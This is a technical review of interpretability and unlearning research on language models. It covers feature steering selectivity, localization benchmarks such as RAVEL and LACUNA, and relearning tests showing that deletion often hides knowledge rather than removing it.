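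For example, suppose steering the past-tense feature changes the log-odds of past tense by 2 and the log-odds of each of the nine voice, sentiment and domain values by 0.5. Its steering selectivity is 2/(9 × 0.5), or 0.44. A value of 1 means the intended effect equals the combined side effects, and a feature with no side effects would have an infinite value.

The table gives the averages for three types of autoencoder. ReLU and Top-K autoencoders differ in how they keep most features inactive. A shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of sentences. The second column gives the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

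| Autoencoder | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

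Every average is below 1, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.25, they totaled four times the intended effect. Each side effect averaged about half the size of the intended one, because the total was spread over the seven to nine values of the other concepts. The best individual results were much better, with an independence of 1.67 for one concept value in Gemma, so some concepts could be changed fairly cleanly. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently worsen the results.

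### Why the effects add up

Two features might cause side effects because they interact, for example if one changes how later layers respond to the other. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately and comparing the sum of their effects with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00.

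Features whose effects add without interacting can still be poorly selective. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3. Steering both raises positive sentiment by 4, as addition predicts, but the first feature still affects two concepts. The side effects therefore seem to come from each feature's own influence on later layers rather than from interactions between them.

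If ablation worked the same way, a developer could estimate the side effects of a large deletion by measuring those of a few small ones and adding them up. But the test covered only effects on science and positive sentiment, and adding up individual effects failed badly for the backup heads in the name-copying task.

### How far steering resembles ablation

Mueller and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that a high disentanglement score predicts what will happen when someone changes a unit. They are weaker evidence about deleting one, mainly because they come from setting a feature to five times its maximum, not to zero. Such a high value takes the model far outside its normal range, where it may respond in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

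Steering also affects every sentence, whereas ablating a feature can change only sentences where the feature is active. If a science feature is inactive in stories about dragons, ablating it can't damage those stories, even if forcing it on would. Ablation might therefore have fewer side effects than the table suggests. It might also have less of the intended effect, because about nine other features would still represent the concept.

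The choice of units also matters because an autoencoder's features are not part of the model, so a developer can't zero them in the published weights. To delete a feature, the developer would have to change the model itself, and that change could affect more than the one feature. The experiment also used a classifier to measure concepts inside the model, and a concept like tense or sentiment is much simpler than the ability to do a task.

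A direct test of whether scores predict damage would ablate growing sets of native neurons or attention heads in order of their scores, then compare how much each capability declines with the decline from ablating random sets. Only retraining the model afterwards could show whether the damage lasts.

### Features that detect and features that control

Mueller and colleagues chose features by how well their activity matched the labels, which is also what disentanglement scores measure. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this method finds the wrong features for changing what a model writes. It distinguishes *input features*, which respond to something in the text, from *output features*, which make the model more likely to write particular words.

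To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. To measure the *output score*, they strongly amplify the feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". The score is high if this makes one of the listed tokens likely to come next.

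One feature in Gemma-2 that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

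Arad and colleagues measured 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of a model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of on-topic tokens per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding random features made no significant difference. This comparison somewhat favours the output score, because the score and the count of on-topic tokens use the same list.

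They also tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model judges the steered text. They report scores two to three times as high as earlier results for autoencoders, but much of that gain came from differences in the test. When they ran it themselves without discarding any features, the scores were 0.293 and 0.387 in the two layers tested. Discarding features raised them to 0.546 and 0.470, improvements of 86% and 21%.

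*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features that point in a similar direction to a classifier for the behaviour worked about as well. This suggests that a concept's influence, like the information about it, is split among several features.

A mismatch between detection and control could explain the side effects that Mueller and colleagues saw, so they repeated their experiment with features chosen by influence. They estimated each feature's contribution to the classifier's output by multiplying the feature's activity by the output's sensitivity to it. These features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

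The output score isn't an adequate replacement for the disentanglement score either, because only ablation can show whether the model needs a feature. Amplifying an early feature may produce no words on its topic, but later layers might still need it to answer a question. For example, a feature that detects the name of a virus could have a low output score, yet ablating it might remove the model's ability to recall facts about the virus.

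### Changing one fact and keeping the others

The measures above treat the intended effect and the side effects separately or as a ratio. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests both with ordinary questions. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

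The test replaces part of a model's activity with activity from another input. Suppose a method has identified the units that carry a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", record the values of those units, and copy them into the model while it completes "Paris is in the continent of". If it answers "Asia", the units pass the *Cause* test. The researchers make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If it still answers "French", the units pass the *Isolation* test. The final score is the average of the two pass rates.

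Unlike ablation or extreme steering, a swap gives the units values that occur on real inputs. It can show whether the units determine an answer and whether they also determine other answers. It doesn't show what the model could still do if the units carried no information, because self-repair or another route to the answer might compensate.

The table shows results for Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues tested the units they had found on new entities, such as cities not used in the search, and on new wordings of the questions. The direction search looks for directions in activity instead of single units.

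| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activity at the chosen position | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected single units | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected single units, trained on both tests | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Directions from the search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from the search, trained on both tests | 60.1% | 65.6% |

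A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, since it would fail every Cause test and pass every Isolation test. Single units scored barely above that, and autoencoder features slightly below it. Directions did clearly better, although even the best result was far from perfect. Including more units generally raised Cause scores and lowered Isolation scores, the same trade-off a developer faces when deciding how many units to ablate.

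Later benchmarks have adopted the test. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to autoencoders by training a mask that selects which features to copy from one city to another. *MIB* (2025) applies it to Gemma-2-2B. When the target was a city's country, swapping all activity scored around or below 50% in every layer, while the direction search was highly accurate in the middle layers. Depth also mattered in Llama2-7B, where the Isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, so the same deletion could isolate the attribute much better in one layer than in another.

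Every method also had trouble separating some attributes. Huang and colleagues could change a city's language without changing its continent, but they could not change its country without changing its language, or its latitude without changing its longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself is the cause. It may store the two facts together, or it may infer the language from the country. In the second case, altering units that were perfectly specific to the country would still change the language.

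## Checking whether the right location was found

An ablation that damages the target capability shows that the model depends on the ablated units, but not that they store the knowledge. A neuron may only pass on an answer that an earlier layer has retrieved. Ablating it stops the model from answering, but the knowledge is still in the weights, and fine-tuning could restore access to it. A developer who chooses units by their disentanglement scores therefore needs a way to check that those units store the knowledge.

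### Why two methods can agree and both be wrong

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method of locating a capability against another is circular. The second method might be attribution, which gives each neuron or weight a share of the credit for the model's output. If the two methods choose the same neurons, the developer learns that they agree, but has no independent record of where the knowledge is. Both might simply favour very active neurons.

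Another common check is to edit the model at the suspected location and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that such an edit doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2024), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, add that a fair assessment needs the best possible edit at the suspected location, because a poor edit there could work less well than a good edit elsewhere even if the location is right.

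Hase and colleagues directly tested whether knowing where a fact is located helps predict where to edit it. They located facts with *causal tracing*, which starts from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They added random noise to the name, which in this example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%, and then restored the original activity in a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back most of the lost probability are supposed to carry the fact.

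One study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single weight matrix in one layer. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work better in layers with a stronger tracing effect. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

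These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

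Replacing an answer is also different from deleting it. An edit can make the model output "Paris" while leaving the weights that produced "Seattle" unchanged. To check whether a method has found those weights, researchers need to know in advance where they are.

### Planting knowledge in known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five localization methods by storing knowledge in neurons they had chosen. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons and fine-tuned only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used each method to try to find those neurons.

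All five methods did much better than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. When the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of those neurons in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

For deletion, though, the neurons a method selects by mistake also matter. The method selected five times as many neurons as the researchers had planted, so at most 20% of its selections could be correct. Even with 80% of the planted neurons on the list, ablating the whole list would switch off about five unrelated neurons for every correct one.

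Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that models had memorised during ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. Because the true location was unknown here, they ablated the neurons that each method chose for one text, then measured how many tokens the model still got right in that text and in the other memorised texts. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

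| How the neurons were chosen | Target text | Other memorised texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (also learns a mask) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activity times size of outgoing weights | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| At random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods ranked in the same order as in the planting test, which suggests that planted knowledge is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge from ordinary training. But the methods that removed the most of the target also did the most damage elsewhere. Ablating the neurons for one address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. This could be a fault of the methods, or the model might use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them.

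Memorised text also seems to be spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, ablating 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased far more of the target text than ablating the same total number in a single layer. The exception was layer 1, where ablation damaged all memorised texts. A developer who looks for the single best layer would probably miss most of the text.

### Where the model looks up a fact

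Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does help with editing, provided the method finds where the model looks up a fact rather than where it turns the fact into an answer. In their account, early layers of neurons add information about an athlete, such as their sport, to the model's internal activity. Later components extract the sport and write it as the next word. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it can be biased towards these later components.

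To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activity. They chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, since that is where the information first appears. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the results with those from editing equally many weights chosen by other methods or at random. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

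The models also gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions, a format the editing hadn't used, over 40% more often after edits to the lookup layers than after the other edits. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the lost accuracy returned when the edits were in the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% when causal tracing had chosen the location. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was much smaller when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport at once.

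After edits based on causal tracing, a classifier could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the model's early layers. It could do so much less accurately after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison is partly circular, because similar classifiers were used to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have that problem.

### When random weights work as well as the right ones

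Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging result in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, 10% of which were to be unlearned (the forget set). Three published methods each chose the 10% of neurons that seemed most relevant to the forget set. The researchers then made the model unlearn the answers by changing only those neurons' outgoing weights. As a control, they repeated this with a random 10% of neurons.

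Because stronger unlearning usually does more damage, the researchers compared the models at a range of strengths. They blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5% and measured forgetting and retention at each step. The area under the curve is higher when a model forgets more for the same loss of other knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the random neurons scored 0.529 and the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo2 7B, random neurons scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542.

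The methods might simply have chosen badly, so Lee and colleagues planted the answers in a known place:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set only.
2. They picked a random 10% of neurons and taught the model the forget set by changing only those neurons' outgoing weights.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing the same weights, as if a perfect method had found them.
4. For comparison, they started again from the model of step 2 and changed a different random 10% instead.

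The experiments used four unlearning methods. WGA and NPO lower the probability of the forget answers, DPO trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget questions. The table gives the average area under the curve over five runs.

| Unlearning method | Llama, planted weights | Llama, other weights | OLMo2, planted weights | OLMo2, other weights |
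| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right weights made no significant difference in any of these comparisons, or on a set of invented personal records. Lee and colleagues then trained the model to match the layer-by-layer activity of the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong weights achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

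In the comparison with other weights, the planted weights were frozen, so they kept exactly the values that had stored the answers, which the scores don't show. Suppose a planted neuron adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. Unlearning elsewhere can train a second neuron to subtract 3 whenever the first is active. The model's behavior and even the layer's total output then look as if the answer had never been learned, but disabling the second neuron brings it back. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether the answers return, so their results show that location hardly matters for suppressing answers, but not whether it matters for removing them.

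### Planting personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues added a test of whether the knowledge comes back. They built LACUNA, a set of models with invented personal data in known weights, from the pretrained models OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B. The data describe 1,200 people, divided into six groups. Each group is assigned a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights, and training on text about its members can change only those weights. Training on ordinary text, mixed in to preserve the models' general abilities, can change all the weights. The researchers left some parts of the models out of this scheme, including the last two blocks. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models could not memorise the data reliably.

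Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so the researchers know which 15% of the eligible weights hold the data to be forgotten. They tested four kinds of data: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. For each kind, they chose 200 people whose details the model had memorised, 100 to forget and 100 to retain. In each unlearning test, the details to forget were of a different kind from those to retain, because some methods did badly otherwise. Forgetting one person's email address while keeping another's would be a harder test.

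*Localization precision* measures whether unlearning changed the right weights. Each weight gets a score, such as the size of its change or how far it moved back towards its value before planting. The precision is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than one outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 5 and 2, and two outside changed by 3 and 1. The weight inside changed more in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignores the mask gets 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues calculated several versions of the score and reported the one most favourable to each method.

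Three of the four methods tested already existed. AlphaEdit rewrites chosen layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update, and SimNPO lowers the probability of the forget answers without choosing a location. The fourth method, an oracle called OracleGrad, is given the forget mask and changes only the weights inside it. It trains the model to get the forget answers wrong and the retain answers right.

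The table shows the results for email addresses. Forget accuracy is the share of tokens in the forget answers that the model still gets right, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Forget accuracy, 1B | Precision, 7B | Forget accuracy, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
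| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The existing methods barely distinguished the right weights from the wrong ones, even when they removed most of the answers. MemFlex and the oracle reached the same forget accuracy in the 7B model, but only the oracle's changes were in the right place. The oracle's precision is high by design, because it could only change weights inside the mask. It is below 1 probably because some of those weights hardly changed.

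The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other memorised personal data that was in neither set, and prompted them 200 times for each person in the forget set. They counted a person's detail as leaked if it appeared correctly at least once. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked email addresses for a large share of the people, SimNPO for fewer, and the oracle for the fewest.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though it changed mostly the wrong weights. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an isolated and unexplained exception. SimNPO also removed phone numbers more completely than the oracle in that model, with a forget accuracy of 1.1% compared with 11.0%. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of data,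 while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

The attack was also fairly weak because it fine-tuned only the last two blocks and used none of the forget data. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model after every method, and the researchers can't tell whether larger models are more robust or the attack works less well on them.

### Does location matter?

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing any particular set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that location matters and that current methods miss the right one. Both results can hold if changing many different sets of weights can hide an answer, but only changing the weights that store it can remove it. Guo and colleagues' retraining results also fit this explanation.

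The evidence for it is still incomplete, because neither planting experiment had both parts of the necessary test. Lee and colleagues compared the right weights with random ones but didn't try to bring the knowledge back. Boglioni and colleagues did try, but they didn't report a version of the oracle restricted to a random 15% of the weights. Some of the oracle's robustness might therefore come from its training objective or from changing fewer weights, rather than from changing the right ones. The oracle also had an advantage that a developer wouldn't normally have, because the facts to retain were in separate weights by design.

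The case that location matters is stronger for ablation. Gradient-based unlearning can train any neuron to offset the target knowledge, but ablation only switches neurons off. When Chang and colleagues ablated random neurons, the models recited the target text almost as well as before. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, provide further evidence from knowledge that researchers had not deliberately inserted. By checking which words the weights promote, they found sets of weights that each seem to encode one concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these weights, while ablating them removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

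The LACUNA oracle's success doesn't show that ablating the same weights would work. The oracle uses gradients to adjust the weights and can give each one a new value. Setting the same 15% of weights to zero would also delete whatever they contribute to ordinary language, which they learned both before and during the planting. The masks also consist of scattered individual weights, not whole neurons or attention heads. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole units and found that the models memorised about as much, so a version of LACUNA suited to ablation seems feasible.

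### Using a disentanglement score as a locator

These experiments suggest two ways a disentanglement score could lead researchers to the wrong location, though none of them used such a score to find planted knowledge.

The score might be higher for units that help output an answer than for units that help retrieve it. A late neuron that is active exactly when the model is about to write "basketball" would look very pure. Ablating it could stop the model from writing the word while early layers still retrieve the athlete's sport. A developer can guard against this by comparing layers to find where the information first appears, as Guo and colleagues did. This works for facts, but not for factors like tense that are apparent from the words themselves.

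The other problem is that the score measures a neuron's activity, while the knowledge may be in its outgoing weights. Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues planted knowledge by changing only those weights. A neuron's activity depends on its incoming weights and its input, so the planting could change the activity only through changes in earlier layers. Suppose a neuron was already active on all text about viruses, and fine-tuning changed its outgoing weights so that it promoted facts about the Gamma variant. Its score would stay almost the same. Any method that uses only activity would have trouble distinguishing this neuron from another that is active on the same text but stores nothing new.

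A developer could measure how serious these problems are by planting invented facts in chosen neurons in a copy of the model, then checking how high those neurons rank on the score. The planting should let the neurons' incoming weights change too, since otherwise the test would be biased against the score. Random neurons and an attribution method would be useful baselines.

The result should include how many wrong units an ablation would affect, because the AUC alone can look far too good. In a model with 66,000 units, of which 66 hold the planted facts, an AUC of 0.99 would still mean that, on average, about 660 other units rank above a planted one. The rarity of the target weights is much of what makes it difficult to choose units to ablate, but the AUC doesn't depend on that rarity, which Boglioni and colleagues consider a strength.

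Even a good result would apply mainly to facts. Researchers have so far planted sentences, fictional authors and personal details, which a model can memorise in a small part of its weights. A skill such as multiplication shares parts with other skills, and ordinary training doesn't confine it to a chosen set of neurons. Chang and colleagues found that their methods recovered more of the neurons holding planted knowledge when it was in 0.1% of neurons than when it was in 1%. A score that fails to locate planted facts is therefore unlikely to locate a skill spread across the network, and could miss the skill even if it locates the facts.

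## Retraining to see whether the capability returns

When a capability came from ordinary training, the developer has no planted location to check against, so they have to judge a deletion by how much training the ablated model would need to perform the task again.

### Why a large loss proves little

An ablation can reduce a model to guessing by breaking only the *readout*, the last step that turns internal information into an answer. Suppose a late layer computes a number *h* that is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and the model's output is *w* × *h*. If the ablation sets the weight *w* to zero, the model can only guess. But the first training example makes *w* slightly positive, and any positive *w* gives the right answer every time, so one update restores full accuracy. If the ablation had destroyed the layers that compute *h*, the model would have had to relearn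 the task.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast in the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. The researchers made the model unlearn 100 batches of text, one after another, by training it to predict that text badly. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the forgotten text. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

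| Learning rate of the unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Before retraining, all three models seemed badly damaged. After retraining, two recovered completely, but the third regained none of its lost abilities, including those it was supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues point out that small changes near the output can make accuracy collapse even when the activity of earlier layers barely changes.

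### The relearning test as a measurement

A developer can set up the test as follows:

1. Split the forget data into a part for retraining and a part for testing, so that nothing in the first part gives away an answer in the second.
2. Fix the number of training examples and steps in advance.
3. Fine-tune the ablated model at several learning rates, test it at regular intervals, and keep the best result.
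4. Do exactly the same to three other models: the original, a data-filtered model, and a copy of the original with equally many random units ablated.

The retraining budget matters because almost any model will learn almost anything with enough training. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to recover knowledge of dangerous biology by fine-tuning, whose longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They describe this as the budget of a limited attacker, and expect even data-filtered models would partly recover with much more data.

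Trying only one learning rate can make a deletion look far more durable than it is. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful text fail. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got its accuracy as high as that of the original model after fine-tuning. This is also a problem for *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which proposes measuring unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn. A method could score well by slowing training at the settings the researchers happened to try.

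How much of the capability returns also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that retraining on text with sentence structures similar to those of the forgotten text restores far more of it than retraining on text about the same topic. A developer who retrains only on topically related documents could therefore miss an easy way to restore the capability.

### Why the data-filtered model is the zero point

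A data-filtered model also improves when someone trains it on forget data, so improvement alone doesn't show that a deletion failed. Training on harmless data can also raise its score. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on the questions about biological threats, probably because they got better at multiple-choice tests. Without the filtered model for comparison, the gain could have been mistaken for returning knowledge.

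One way to use the reference models is to calculate

share recovered = (*A* − *F*) / (*O* − *F*)

where *A*, *F* and *O* are the test accuracies of the ablated, filtered and original models, each after the same retraining. If these are 60%, 40% and 80%, the share recovered is 0.5. Dividing the ablated model's accuracy by the original's would give 0.75, because that ratio counts what any model could have learned from the retraining data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, makes a similar comparison and finds that many unlearned models regain the knowledge faster than a model that never had it.

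A model can match the filtered model before retraining and still relearn the capability faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random initial weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference must come from something retained in the bilingual model's weights.

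Training a filtered copy of a large model is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models under a computing contract worth $476,000. It is cheaper to teach an existing model invented facts and then delete them, because the model as it was before learning them is a perfect filtered model for those facts.

### Deleting concept neurons and retraining

Lo, Cohen and Barez come closest to running this test on ablated units in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked neurons by how much their average activity differed between place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models.

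The table shows F1 for all types of name together. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect result is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and pruned neurons | Before | Just after pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
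| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion, but two epochs of retraining restored almost all of it. Without retraining, the deletion would have looked successful.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning. Lo and colleagues retrained with the same settings as the original fine-tuning, which took only three epochs, so DistilBERT may simply have learned the task a second time. To find out, they would have needed to compare it with a pruned model that had never learned to find names. The results for DistilGPT2 show why the other two references are useful. Its score ended above its starting point, presumably because the original model would also have improved with eight more epochs. Pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking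 hadn't found the neurons this model depended on most.

The deletion was also not specific. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by 95% for place names and by 96% over all types of name. This is unsurprising with half of all neurons removed, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about the small, specific deletion that a high disentanglement score is supposed to allow.

Lo and colleagues also tracked where the concept reappeared. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the neurons most responsive to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift to the layer before the last, while in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly. Because the measure ranks neurons against each other and always puts half of them in the responsive group, it can show where the concept is strongest but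 not how much of it has returned.

The neurons that took over had often responded to related concepts before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to a mixture of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", a mix of place-related words and some of its original ones. Lo and colleagues warn that a neuron's old and new concepts are only loosely linked. But if this neuron is typical, a second deletion would be harder than the first, because the capability would be in neurons that also respond to other concepts.

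### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on forgotten facts teaches it those facts again, so a relearning test shouldn't retrain on the same facts it tests. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge that was still in the weights after unlearning.

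The retraining test approximates a strict definition of removal. Under this definition, a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if its final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the other year been correct. In the terms used for disentanglement scores, the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights is zero.

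Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the text to be forgotten, one disturbs its internal activity on that text, and one trains it on wrong answers. Each set of facts had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had forgotten the facts in only one format couldn't pass.

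For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for historical dates, general knowledge and biology when the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when one method was applied so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

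The 88% includes correct guesses, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, correcting for guessing would lower the figure to 79%. Even then, the methods would have hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which may be close to complete removal. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate slightly above 30% would mean that nothing came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, and that these are easier to reverse. Tests on planted facts may therefore overstate how durable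 a deletion would be for ordinary knowledge. The same caution applies to Boglioni and colleagues, who planted data in known weights, unlearned it, and found that it resisted attempts to bring it back.

None of these methods switches units off, and the test may be less likely to detect knowledge that remains after an ablation. Gradient-based unlearning can suppress many facts through one shared change, so retraining on some of them restores the rest. Ablation blocks facts in this shared way only if it breaks a common readout. If each fact instead has its own dormant copy, retraining on some facts need not restore the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model. However, when they tested a model that had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's, retraining raised accuracy on the hidden ones from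 35% to 83%.

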